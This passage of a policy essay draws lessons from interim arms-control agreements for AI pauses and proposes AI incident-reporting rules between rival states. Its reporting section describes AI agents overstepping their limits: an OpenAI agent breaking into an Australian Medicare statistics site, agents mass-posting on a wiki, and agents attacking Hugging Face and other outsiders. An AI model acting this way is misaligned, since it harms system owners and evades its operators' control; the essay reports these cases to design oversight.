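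The reply is strong against a long, unconditional pause that nobody can check, but weaker against the other options. The winner of the race would not take all if it lost control of its AI, and even if it kept control, its advantage might be brief if rivals could steal its models. A country can also slow down without giving up its lead. If the United States were six months ahead, it could offer to pause its largest training runs for one month, starting only once China had accepted the same terms and allowed some form of inspection. If China refused, the United States would lose nothing. If China accepted and cheated, it might gain a month, but the United States would have a chance to discover the cheating before risking a longer pause.

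## What earlier interim agreements achieved

Governments have several times limited a dangerous technology before they had a lasting agreement or a complete way to verify one. Six cases are useful for judging a proposal on AI: a halt to nuclear tests, a freeze on missile launchers, a ban on biological weapons, a mutual withdrawal of short-range nuclear weapons, a six-month deal on Iran's nuclear programme, and a pause in genetic research that scientists organised themselves. Some of these commitments gave governments or scientists time to work out better ones. The Soviet Union, however, hid an enormous breach of the biological weapons ban for nearly twenty years.

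### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Between 1953 and 1958, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and people around the world came to fear the fallout (Burr and Montford, *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, 2003). At the end of March 1958, the Soviet government announced that it was stopping its tests. That summer, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how states could check compliance with a test ban. They concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect explosions in the atmosphere down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT, and 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons.

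The day after the Geneva Meeting of Experts ended, President Eisenhower offered to stop American nuclear tests for one year from the start of talks on a permanent ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts Proposing Negotiations*, 1958). Each government announced its own halt without signing an agreement, and monitored the others with its own instruments.

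The moratorium nearly failed in its first week. The talks opened on 31 October, and the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons on 1 and 3 November. The Australian prime minister, Robert Menzies, later called this a "flagrant breach of faith" in *Statement by the Prime Minister*, although Khrushchev had agreed only to the talks, not to a halt in testing. On 7 November, in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said that the tests had released the United States from its offer, but that it would not resume testing for the time being. The Soviet Union then stopped too, and none of the three countries exploded another nuclear weapon for nearly 34 months. If Eisenhower had resumed testing at once, there would probably have been no moratorium.

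The promises became looser over time. In August 1959, the United States extended its halt on nuclear testing to the end of the year, and the Soviet government said it would not resume testing unless the Western powers did, according to The Press' *Atom Tests* (1959). Eisenhower then let the American promise lapse, saying in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959) that the United States was free to test but would announce any resumption in advance. France, which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960, so the Soviet government could later argue that a Western power had broken the Soviet condition.

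Meanwhile, the negotiators could not agree on how to tell an underground test from an earthquake. By the early 1960s, the United States was asking for about 20 visits a year to the sites of suspicious tremors. It later lowered its request to between eight and ten, and President Kennedy would have considered five. The Soviet Union would accept three at most. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found out how weak the country was. An American mistake had made the dispute worse. In January 1959, officials announced that tests were much harder to distinguish from earthquakes than the Geneva scientists had thought. But air force analysts had overestimated how often small earthquakes occurred in the Soviet Union, and their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years.

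The Soviet Union announced on 30 August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and began two days later. American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet armed forces wanted tests for missile defence and other weapons, and that the Berlin crisis had added a political motive (U.S. State Department, *Brief of Special National Intelligence Estimate*, 1961). They thought Moscow had probably decided in late July, after preparing its test sites for many months. They could not rule out secret Soviet tests during the moratorium, and the CIA (1961) noted that if there had been any, some of the new explosions would be designed to exploit the results. The two sides tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962.

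The United States was less ready. Within a year of the halt, many of the testing experts at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, had moved to other work, as Thorn and Westervelt (1987) recall in *Hydronuclear Experiments*. The laboratory had also found that some weapons might produce a nuclear explosion if their conventional explosives went off by accident. It secretly ran 35 small experiments to study this risk, the largest of which released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. The government ruled that these were not weapon tests. Thorn and Westervelt, who wrote for a laboratory with an interest in testing, conclude that a moratorium can seriously endanger a country that relies on nuclear weapons. Their account also shows that even a state that intends to keep its promise may have to decide in private what the promise covers.

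In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere alone, which would need no inspections. The Soviet Union had just resumed such tests and refused, according to the Arms Control Association's *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*. After the Cuban missile crisis frightened both sides, they accepted a similar idea. The treaty of 5 August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but allowed them underground. It ended the superpowers' atmospheric tests, although France and China never signed it and both later tested in the atmosphere. The superpowers moved their testing underground, and the State Department, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, acknowledges that the treaty had little practical effect on weapons development.

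### The freeze on missile launchers

On 26 May 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Interim Agreement on strategic offensive arms, usually known as SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. An official summary in the Aerospace Corporation's *Interim Agreement* (2021) describes it as "a holding action" to allow time for further negotiations. For five years, neither side would start building fixed land-based launchers for intercontinental missiles. Each could add launchers on submarines, up to a ceiling, if it dismantled an equal number of older ones.

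| Launchers | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| On land, in 1972 | 1,054 | 1,618 (American estimate) |
| On submarines, before any replacements | 656 | 740 |
| On submarines, ceiling | 710 | 950 |

The freeze was a better bargain for the United States than these numbers make it look. The United States had not added a missile launcher since 1967, while the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 land-based missiles a year, according to the Federation of American Scientists. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, compared the freeze with what would happen without one, as Sen would recommend. The Soviet Union kept its larger numbers and avoided limits on most new technology.

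Each side monitored the other by national technical means, which are a state's own methods of observation, such as satellites and signals intelligence. Both promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring or deliberately hide launchers. Monitoring was feasible because missile silos take a long time to build and satellites can photograph them. The parties took their suspicions to a joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, which met in private. The American commissioner, Robert Buchheim, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (*Briefing on SALT I Compliance*, 1979) that this confidentiality made the exchanges more candid, though it conflicted with the American preference for openness.

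The commission could not repair gaps in the text. The two sides had agreed that a silo must not become "significantly" larger, meaning by more than 10–15%, but not on what counted as a heavy missile. The United States announced its own definition, which the Soviet Union did not accept, and Moscow later deployed a much larger missile in place of one of its light ones. A State Department report described in *Trying to Soothe SALT's Critics* found that Moscow had taken full advantage of the loopholes but committed no clear-cut violation.

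The agreement's biggest gap was that it did not limit missiles that could carry several warheads and aim each at a different target, which both countries were developing. Kieninger (2016), in *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*, explains that President Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger expected to keep the American lead in this technology. In 1969, Gerard Smith, the head of the American arms control agency, warned that leaving a weapon out would "divert the arms race into the permitted channels". The Soviet Union began deploying such missiles in 1974 and added about 500 warheads a year to its land-based force. By June 1979, the United States had 656 submarine launchers, the same number as in 1972, but 496 of them held missiles with multiple warheads, according to official data reproduced by FAS (1979).

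Kieninger blames the agreement for spurring the arms race. That is hard to prove, since the United States had begun testing these missiles in 1968 and would probably have deployed them anyway. But the freeze did not limit the most important form of competition. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) describes how the growing number of Soviet warheads then prompted a massive American military build-up.

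The agreement expired in October 1977 without a successor. That August, the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, had agreed that informal parallel statements would be the best way to extend it, as Secretary of State Cyrus Vance reported in *Telegram From the Department of State to the White House* (1977). President Carter planned for each side to say that it would keep to the limits while negotiations continued, as long as the other did too. Both governments made such statements in September. They signed a successor, SALT II, in June 1979, but the United States never ratified it. According to FAS, both sides still promised to observe it, but President Reagan accused Moscow of violations and abandoned the limits in May 1986. Together, the five-year freeze and its unratified successor had restrained the two arsenals for fourteen years.

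### Biological weapons, where nobody could check

President Nixon renounced biological weapons on 25 November 1969 and ordered the destruction of American stocks. This was a unilateral promise with no end date. The United States gave up relatively little, because Nixon's advisers considered the weapons unreliable and the country could deter attacks with nuclear weapons. Nixon also hoped to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap means of mass killing.

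The renunciation helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It placed an indefinite ban on developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons, but provided for no inspections. A state that suspected a breach could consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

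The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its programme. Within about two years it had created Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that secretly developed weapons. When anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson and colleagues later showed, in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory. American officials accused Moscow of breaking the convention, and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Soviet noncompliance* covers this accusation among many other disputes. But American officials could not prove the scale of the breach until a senior Soviet scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

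A weapons laboratory can look like a vaccine factory, so satellites could do little to detect violations. Without checks, the United States also could not show that it had kept its own promise. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, recalls in *Biohazard* (1999) that Soviet specialists did not believe Nixon and thought the Americans had merely hidden their programme. Inspections might therefore have made cheating harder and removed one reason for it. The convention gave almost no protection while the Soviet programme stayed secret, but it did give other governments a rule to which they could hold Russia once the truth came out.

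### The nuclear withdrawals of 1991

After the failed coup in Moscow in August 1991, American officials feared that the Soviet Union would break up and lose control of thousands of small nuclear weapons. On 27 September, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range missile warheads, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships. He asked Moscow to do the same, and President Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later. Russian President Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992.

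The promises had no end date, and neither side could inspect the other's warheads. Even so, by July 1992 the United States had taken the weapons off its ships, and the short-range weapons in the other former Soviet republics had been moved to Russia. American officials later complained that Russia had not finished the job, but outsiders could not establish how many warheads were left.

The method's main advantage was speed. Negotiators would have needed years to agree on how to count small warheads, and the Soviet Union would dissolve within three months. The method worked because both governments wanted these weapons under tighter control whatever the other did, and each kept a large long-range arsenal. Neither was therefore in a prisoner's dilemma, as described in the previous section. A government should be wary of copying the method where a rival would gain a lot by keeping what it had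 promised to give up.

### The interim deal with Iran

On 24 November 2013, Iran reached a Joint Plan of Action with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany. The six countries feared that Iran could use its enrichment plants, which produce fuel for power stations, to make material for a bomb. The plan took effect on 20 January 2014 for six months and was renewable by mutual consent.

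Iran agreed to stop enriching uranium above 5%, stop expanding its main nuclear sites, and dilute or convert its roughly 200 kilograms of nearly 20% enriched uranium, which was much closer to bomb material. In return, it received $4.2 billion of its frozen money in instalments and relief from some sanctions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had daily access to the two enrichment plants and reported regularly on whether Iran was complying.

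By July 2014, Iran had diluted or converted all its 20% enriched uranium, but the negotiators had not finished a lasting agreement. They extended the plan to November and then to mid-2015. Each side lost little by the extensions, because Iran was still receiving money and the other governments could see that its programme had not advanced. On 14 July 2015 the negotiators concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, which limited enrichment for up to fifteen years. American officials estimated that it lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year.

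The comprehensive agreement that followed was less durable than the interim one. President Trump, who considered it a bad deal, withdrew the United States in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, even though IAEA inspectors had repeatedly found Iran in compliance. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021. In June 2025, when Iran had more than 400 kilograms of this material, Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. UN sanctions returned that September.

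### The pause in genetic research

By the early 1970s, biologists could join DNA from different organisms. Some feared they might accidentally create bacteria that spread cancer or resisted antibiotics. In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment until an international meeting had considered the risks. They also urged caution with a third kind but did not ask anyone to stop it.

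About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975, seven months after the letter. They agreed that most of the work could resume under safety precautions matched to its risk, and that the most dangerous experiments should wait. In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into rules for the scientists it paid.

Nobody inspected laboratories during the pause, but few groups had the necessary skills, they knew one another, and a scientist who ignored the letter would have had trouble publishing the results. In *Asilomar 1975: DNA Modification Secured* (2008), Berg wrote that everyone had observed the pause. He was not a neutral judge, since he had helped organise it, but historians have found no major breach. Berg added that most of the researchers worked for public institutions and could speak freely, unlike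 the many biologists who later worked for companies.

### What the better results had in common

The more successful agreements often covered something that others could count, ran for a short term, benefited both sides, and had follow-up talks that were already under way or scheduled.

| Case | Could others check? | Term | Follow-up talks | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test moratorium | Yes in the air, only partly underground | One year, then open-ended | Under way but deadlocked | For nearly 34 months |
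| Launcher freeze | Yes, by satellite | Five years | Began within six months | Yes, and beyond its expiry |
| Biological weapons ban | No | Unlimited | None on inspection until the 1990s | No, the Soviet Union broke it |
| Withdrawals of 1991 | Hardly | None set | None planned | Mostly, as far as outsiders know |
| Interim deal with Iran | Yes, by daily inspection | Six months, renewable | Under way | Yes, until a lasting deal replaced it |
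| Genetic research pause | Informally, by colleagues | Until a conference | Planned from the start | Yes |

A gain for both sides seems to matter most. The 1991 withdrawals had none of the other three features and still largely worked. When the Soviet government came to value new tests more than the moratorium, nothing else held it back. A countable object matters more when one side has a strong motive to cheat, as with launchers and uranium. It is less clear that a short term helps a promise last, but in the launcher freeze and the deal with Iran, it let governments accept terms they would have rejected as permanent and made them decide again once they knew more.

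Follow-up talks help only if they can succeed. The nuclear test ban negotiators met for years while their governments' promises not to test weakened. They might have done better to agree sooner to the treaty they eventually reached, which banned the tests everyone could detect and left underground tests for later. But an earlier treaty of this kind would still have allowed the arms race to continue.

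### The trouble with learning from famous cases

These six cases are a poor sample because people remember pauses that led to a treaty or ended in a spectacular breach, and forget proposals that a government rejected at the first meeting. An official who studied only signed agreements would overestimate the chance of getting one. A fairer test would be to list every serious proposal for restraint from a period such as the 1950s and count how many led to an agreement.

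Compliance can also look more impressive than it is. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states often comply because they promised little more than they would have done anyway. The United States had no plans for more land-based launchers in 1972 and saw little use for biological weapons in 1969. The *Special SALT BriefNotes* even concede that the Soviet Union may not have intended to exceed its existing number of missiles. If so, the freeze changed less than its good record suggests, though it may still have been worth having because the United States no longer had to plan for the worst.

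### How far the comparison with AI holds

Governments owned the weapons in most of these cases. Eisenhower could stop American tests by giving an order, whereas a president who wanted to stop a training run at OpenAI or Google would need legal authority or the company's consent. The companies also have investors and customers who lose money when work stops. A national promise on AI is therefore harder to keep, and foreign governments have more reason to doubt it. The difficulty is smaller than in an industry with thousands of firms, because only a few companies can train frontier models. But Berg's pause is weak evidence that these companies would restrain themselves, since its participants were mostly academics with little money at stake.

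AI also spreads as software. Unlike a missile silo, a trained model is a set of files that anyone who obtains them can copy in hours and run elsewhere. An agreement like the launcher freeze could therefore count large data centres or training runs, but it could not account for every copy of a finished model. No agreement can reliably recall a model once its developer has published it, whereas Iran could dilute its uranium while inspectors watched, so limits on AI have to take effect before training or before release.

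The history of multiple warheads applies almost directly to limits on training compute. A cap on compute would be like a cap on launchers, and better training methods would be like fitting more warheads to each missile. If better methods doubled what developers could achieve with a given amount of compute each year, then after five years under a fixed cap they could train models that would have needed 32 times the permitted compute at the start. A five-year term suited missile silos because they changed slowly, but a compute cap would need a much earlier review.

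A general halt to AI would sacrifice far more civilian benefit than a halt to bomb tests, which had almost no peaceful use. Uranium enrichment and genetic research are better comparisons because both had peaceful uses. The interim deal let Iran continue enriching uranium to 5%, and Berg's group asked for a halt to only two kinds of experiment. Both defined the dangerous part of an activity narrowly and left the rest alone. That is harder with AI, because the same general-purpose model may help one user design a medicine and another attack a hospital's computers. The ozone agreements are also a closer comparison than the weapons treaties, because they restricted chemicals that companies sold for ordinary uses.

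Diplomacy is also slow. SALT II took almost seven years from the first meeting to signature, and negotiators extended the interim deal with Iran twice before they agreed on the text of a final one. If AI develops as quickly as some companies expect, a pause could end long before its successor is drafted. Governments could save time by preparing the next agreement before the interim one takes effect.

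The lessons from these cases that apply best to AI concern how rival governments behave. They exploited undefined words, misread ambiguous evidence and prepared for the possibility that a promise would end. The Soviet Union could test within two days of announcing in 1961 that it would resume, because it had been preparing its sites for many months. Los Alamos lost much of its testing expertise within a year of the halt and recovered part of it through safety experiments. Similarly, an AI developer could resume quickly after a pause only if it had kept its chips and staff together. Each government would therefore have a reason to keep its developers ready, and each might take the other's readiness as a sign that it meant to break the pause.

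## Drafting transparency and incident-reporting undertakings

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the break-in by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. It reported a "security vulnerability" and said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patient records.

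Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after it arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

The news took 92 days to reach Albanese's office. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the break-in and at least 29 more to tell Services Australia, and the Australian government took the last nine to pass it on. A rule that gave companies one day to report a known incident would have shortened only the second of these delays. A reporting undertaking also has to require companies to look for incidents and governments to be ready to receive reports.

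### What should trigger a report

A state could promise to report when a company starts a large training run, when tests reveal a dangerous capability, or when something goes wrong.

The start of training is the easiest reporting trigger to define, since the parties need only agree on an amount of compute. A report at that point gives a government months to prepare. Companies should report training runs to their own governments, and rival governments should exchange this information only to check compliance with an agreed limit, because knowing who is ahead can make a race more dangerous.

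A dangerous capability is harder to define, because two laboratories can test the same model and disagree about whether it has one. One solution is to use the companies' own definitions. In the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable and to monitor how close their models came. A state could promise to tell the others whenever a company on its territory crossed such a threshold. But a company with vague thresholds would have less to report.

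The main difficulty in drafting an incident-reporting undertaking is deciding what counts as an incident. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must report serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. In 2026, OpenAI agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that this fits neither category cleanly. The episode caused no measurable harm, but other developers would want to know that agents had behaved this way.

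States could avoid part of this problem by defining an incident by what the AI did. For example, they could cover any case in which an AI system enters, alters or disrupts a computer system in another party's territory without the owner's permission. The definition should apply even if the system did no harm or was taking part in a test. It would cover the Medicare break-in but might miss the wiki if anyone was allowed to post there, so the parties could also exchange a quarterly summary of cases in which agents escaped their limits without breaking into anything. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges a country's reporting system partly by whether it covers near misses. Its other criteria include an official channel, a legal duty to report, arrangements for sharing reports and published records of real cases.

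Only some AI incidents need urgent reporting. The International Health Regulations of 2005, which *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) lists among its references, offer a way to decide which ones. Officials ask whether an outbreak has a serious effect on public health, is unusual, is likely to spread to other countries, and is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If any two are true, they must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. For AI, the questions could be whether the agent is still active, whether copies of it are running elsewhere, whether it entered an essential service, and whether the victim might mistake the incident for a deliberate attack.

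### Who reports, and what protects them

The company running the AI system usually has the best records, so it should report to its own government, which then tells the other state. But the company may learn of an incident after the victim does. OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it several weeks later, according to *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). A victim should therefore also be able to start the reporting process. The undertaking should cover government laboratories too, since Britain's AI Security Institute was running the agents that attacked outsiders in July.

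Companies will look less hard for incidents if finding one mainly brings them trouble. After the Hugging Face attack, 15 American states demanded the preservation of evidence, and California's attorney general reportedly opened an investigation. Aviation partly addresses this problem through a system described in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the aviation regulator, so staff do not have to admit mistakes to the body that could punish them. *Beyond Training* (2026) endorses the legal scholar Chatzipanagiotis's proposal to bring two aviation principles into the EU's AI rules, by separating reports from liability and giving investigations to an independent authority.

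*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that India was the only one of the twenty to leave out penalties deliberately, to encourage reporting to its national AI incident database. Protection for companies that report should have limits. A government could promise not to use a company's report as evidence against it, but still punish reckless conduct proven by other evidence and penalise any company that hides an incident.

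### What to share before and during training

In the Seoul commitments, companies promised to be open with the public unless this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. They would still share more sensitive details with trusted bodies such as their home governments. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) considers how this could work in practice and proposes eight kinds of information to share.

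| Information | Use to a government | Main worry about publishing it |
|---|---|---|
| Start and end dates of training | Testers and cyber-defence teams can plan | Competitors learn when a release is coming |
| Expected compute | Shows whether the run will cross a legal threshold | Competitors learn about costs and performance |
| Description of the training data | Biological data may point to dangerous abilities | The data may be a trade secret |
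| Expected capabilities and risks | Gives time to prepare | Competitors learn about performance |
| Plans for monitoring during training | Shows whether the company would notice surprises | Could reveal security weaknesses |
| Location, owner, power source and size of the data centre | Helps rule out secret training runs | Could help attackers and reveal costs |
| Security measures | Shows whether the model is safe from theft | Could help attackers |
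| Who will test the model, and with what time and support | Shows whether the testing is serious | Very little |

Belfield argues that the burden would be small, because companies need all of this information for their own planning. The public would learn only whether the company's security measures met its commitments, while the home government would see the details. For most of the other items, Belfield does not settle how to balance commercial secrecy against public benefit, so a government drafting an undertaking would have to decide this for each item.

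Several of the items are more useful together, because officials can check one against another. Suppose a company declares a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP that lasted 90 days on 50,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. Even at 40% of their top speed, the chips would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, three times the declared figure. There may be an innocent reason for the discrepancy, such as chips set aside for other work, but officials would know to ask the company about it.

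Belfield's analysis concerns companies, the public and home governments. The list of testers is the easiest item for states to share with each other, and it would let them compare how thoroughly each country examines its models. The location and security of data centres would be among the last details a government disclosed to a rival.

### What the law already requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice sets deadlines for these reports. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Fines under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, are much lower. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025),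 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own safety framework.

| Rule | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|
| India's cybersecurity rule, which covers AI-assisted attacks | 6 hours | National computer emergency response team |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm | EU AI Office and national authorities |
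| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | State emergency office, or another suitable authority if lives are in danger |
| OpenAI's voluntary framework | 6 or 12 business days, longer for complex cases involving outsiders | The public |

The incidents SB 53 covers mostly involve death, injury or a risk of catastrophe. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover events such as the wiki posts. The EU's reporting duties are stronger, but the reports go to European authorities, and governments elsewhere have no right to see them.

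OpenAI announced its own framework on 16 September, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. According to Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, any employee can flag a case and can appeal to senior leaders if managers decide against disclosure. The slowest track generally applies to complex cases involving third parties, the cases foreign governments most need to hear about. Delaying publication in such cases is reasonable because the victim may need time to fix a weakness. But the company can warn the victim privately at once, so an undertaking should set separate deadlines for warning and publication.

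It should also state those deadlines in hours or days. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* examined 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents and found that their time limits, where they had any, were not comparable. If states promised only to report "in line with national law", one state might hear about an incident within six hours and another after two weeks.

### How a channel between rivals would work

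The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to open a channel for AI incidents but did not define an incident. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Washington had proposed an alert system for incidents that amount to national security threats. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who warned that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". A channel that carries messages between the two governments, with no international body above them, should satisfy that condition.

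After agreeing on a definition, each government would name an office that can receive a message at any hour. The Medicare case illustrates why an ordinary mailbox is not enough. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* says that the company generally follows the recipient's procedure and prefers security email addresses. This is sensible for a flaw in commercial software, but when an agent has broken into a government system, somebody with authority to act needs to know the same day. The two offices should also exchange test messages every month to confirm that both are answering.

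The first notice should be short, because a government that waits for certainty will send it too late. It should cover what the AI did, where and when, whether it is still active, whether anyone ordered its actions, and what the recipient should do immediately. The sender can mark anything it does not yet know. Follow-up messages would correct the first account and explain the cause, and the recipient would have a right to ask questions and get answers by a set date.

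Finally, the parties need rules against misuse of incident notices. The recipient should use the information only to contain the incident and prevent similar ones, and should not share it without permission. A notice should not count as an admission of legal responsibility, but it should not excuse the sender either. If it did, a state could disguise espionage as the work of a runaway agent. The recipient will want logs that support the sender's account.

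### Lessons from nuclear accidents and naval incidents

The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl explosion of 26 April 1986 only two days later, after instruments at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. In September, states adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. It obliges a state to notify others "forthwith" of an accident that may send radioactive material across a border in amounts that could affect another state's safety. The state must first report the nature, time and place of the accident, and later its cause, the weather, radiation measurements and protective steps. Each state names a contact point, and the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps its own open at all times. Recipients may use the information freely unless the sender gave it in confidence.

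The convention has a weakness that an AI agreement should avoid. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium. *Airborne Concentrations and Chemical Considerations of Radioactive Ruthenium from an Undeclared Major Nuclear Release in 2017* (Masson et al., 2019) traced it to the southern Urals, but Russia denied responsibility and no state reported an accident. The amounts that reached other countries were too small to harm anyone, so even a state that admitted the release could have argued that it had no duty to report it. Defining a reportable AI incident by what the system did, rather than by harm to other countries, would leave less room for this argument. AI incidents are also harder to detect, because an intruding agent leaves nothing like fallout for neighbours to measure.

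The American and Soviet navies faced a problem closer to that of two AI rivals, since their ships often met and each side could mistake an accident for an attack. Their Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972 required captains to keep their distance and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. The navies promised to give three to five days' notice of activities dangerous to shipping and to exchange information about collisions through naval attachés. Officers from both sides met every year to review the incidents in private. The agreement was easier to accept because it didn't limit the size of either fleet.

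For AI, the advance notice could be a warning before any test that gives agents with hacking skills live internet access. The annual meeting would also suit AI if engineers attended. The American and Chinese armed forces already have a working group on crisis communication, which met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels* (2026). The group could lend the AI channel experienced staff. But in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary. A duty to acknowledge every message would make ignoring one a breach, though it would not force a government to answer.

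### An example with hours and recipients

Suppose a company in country A is testing an agent, and the agent breaks into the appointment system of a hospital in country B. The reporting period in the table starts when the company first has good reason to suspect the break-in.

| Time | Who acts | What they do | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Company | Stops the agent and saves its logs | Nobody yet |
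| 6 hours | Company | Reports what it knows | A's contact office |
| 8 hours | A's contact office | Sends the first notice | B's contact office, which acknowledges it within an hour |
| 10 hours | B's contact office | Passes on the warning | Hospital and B's cyber-defence team |
| 24 hours | Company, through A | Sends the accounts, addresses and commands the agent used | B's cyber-defence team only |
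| 72 hours | A's contact office | Reports what data the agent touched and whether similar agents did the same | B's contact office |
| 30 days | Independent investigators in A | Explain the cause and what the company has changed | B in full, other parties in summary |
| End of the year | Both governments | Publish the number of incidents | The public |

The first notice might read: "An AI agent tested by a company here entered your hospital's appointment system on Monday night. Nobody ordered this. The company has stopped the agent. We do not know whether it copied records. Please disconnect the system and call us." A government can write this in a few minutes. The six-hour limit for the company is demanding, but it matches the Indian rule and does not require a finished investigation.

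If this timetable had applied to the Medicare case from 12 August, Australia's contact office would have heard that day, about four weeks before OpenAI's email but still almost eight weeks after the break-in. The parties could shorten that eight-week delay by requiring companies to check, within seven days, the outside connections of any agent with internet access. A working check would have found the Medicare break-in by 26 June. Companies would have to automate most of the search because there are billions of runs to examine, and they would miss some cases.

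### Whether companies keep their promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and sharing information. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators. For each company, two researchers looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024 that it had done what it promised. They agreed on about three-quarters of the scores and settled the rest with their colleagues.

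The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The average there was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. (The body of the paper also gives an average of 22.9%, which is too high to fit the scores it describes.) All 16 had joined a forum for exchanging information, but only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared non-public information with the government. A company could therefore meet an undertaking to "take part in information sharing" without telling anyone about an incident.

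These scores measure public evidence, which companies had mostly not promised to publish, so some may have done more than they showed. A company could also score well for things it would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on how they have met each promise and what they changed because of it.

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks that 12 companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. Most companies scored near zero on finding previously unknown risks, and none reached 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Plans for dealing with a loss of control were also very limited.

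That benchmark is demanding for a young industry, but a company that copied the best of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the gap is avoidable. The study covers what companies wrote rather than what they did, and the wording was often too vague to check. For example, many companies said they "may consider" a step such as pausing development, which they could honour without taking that step.

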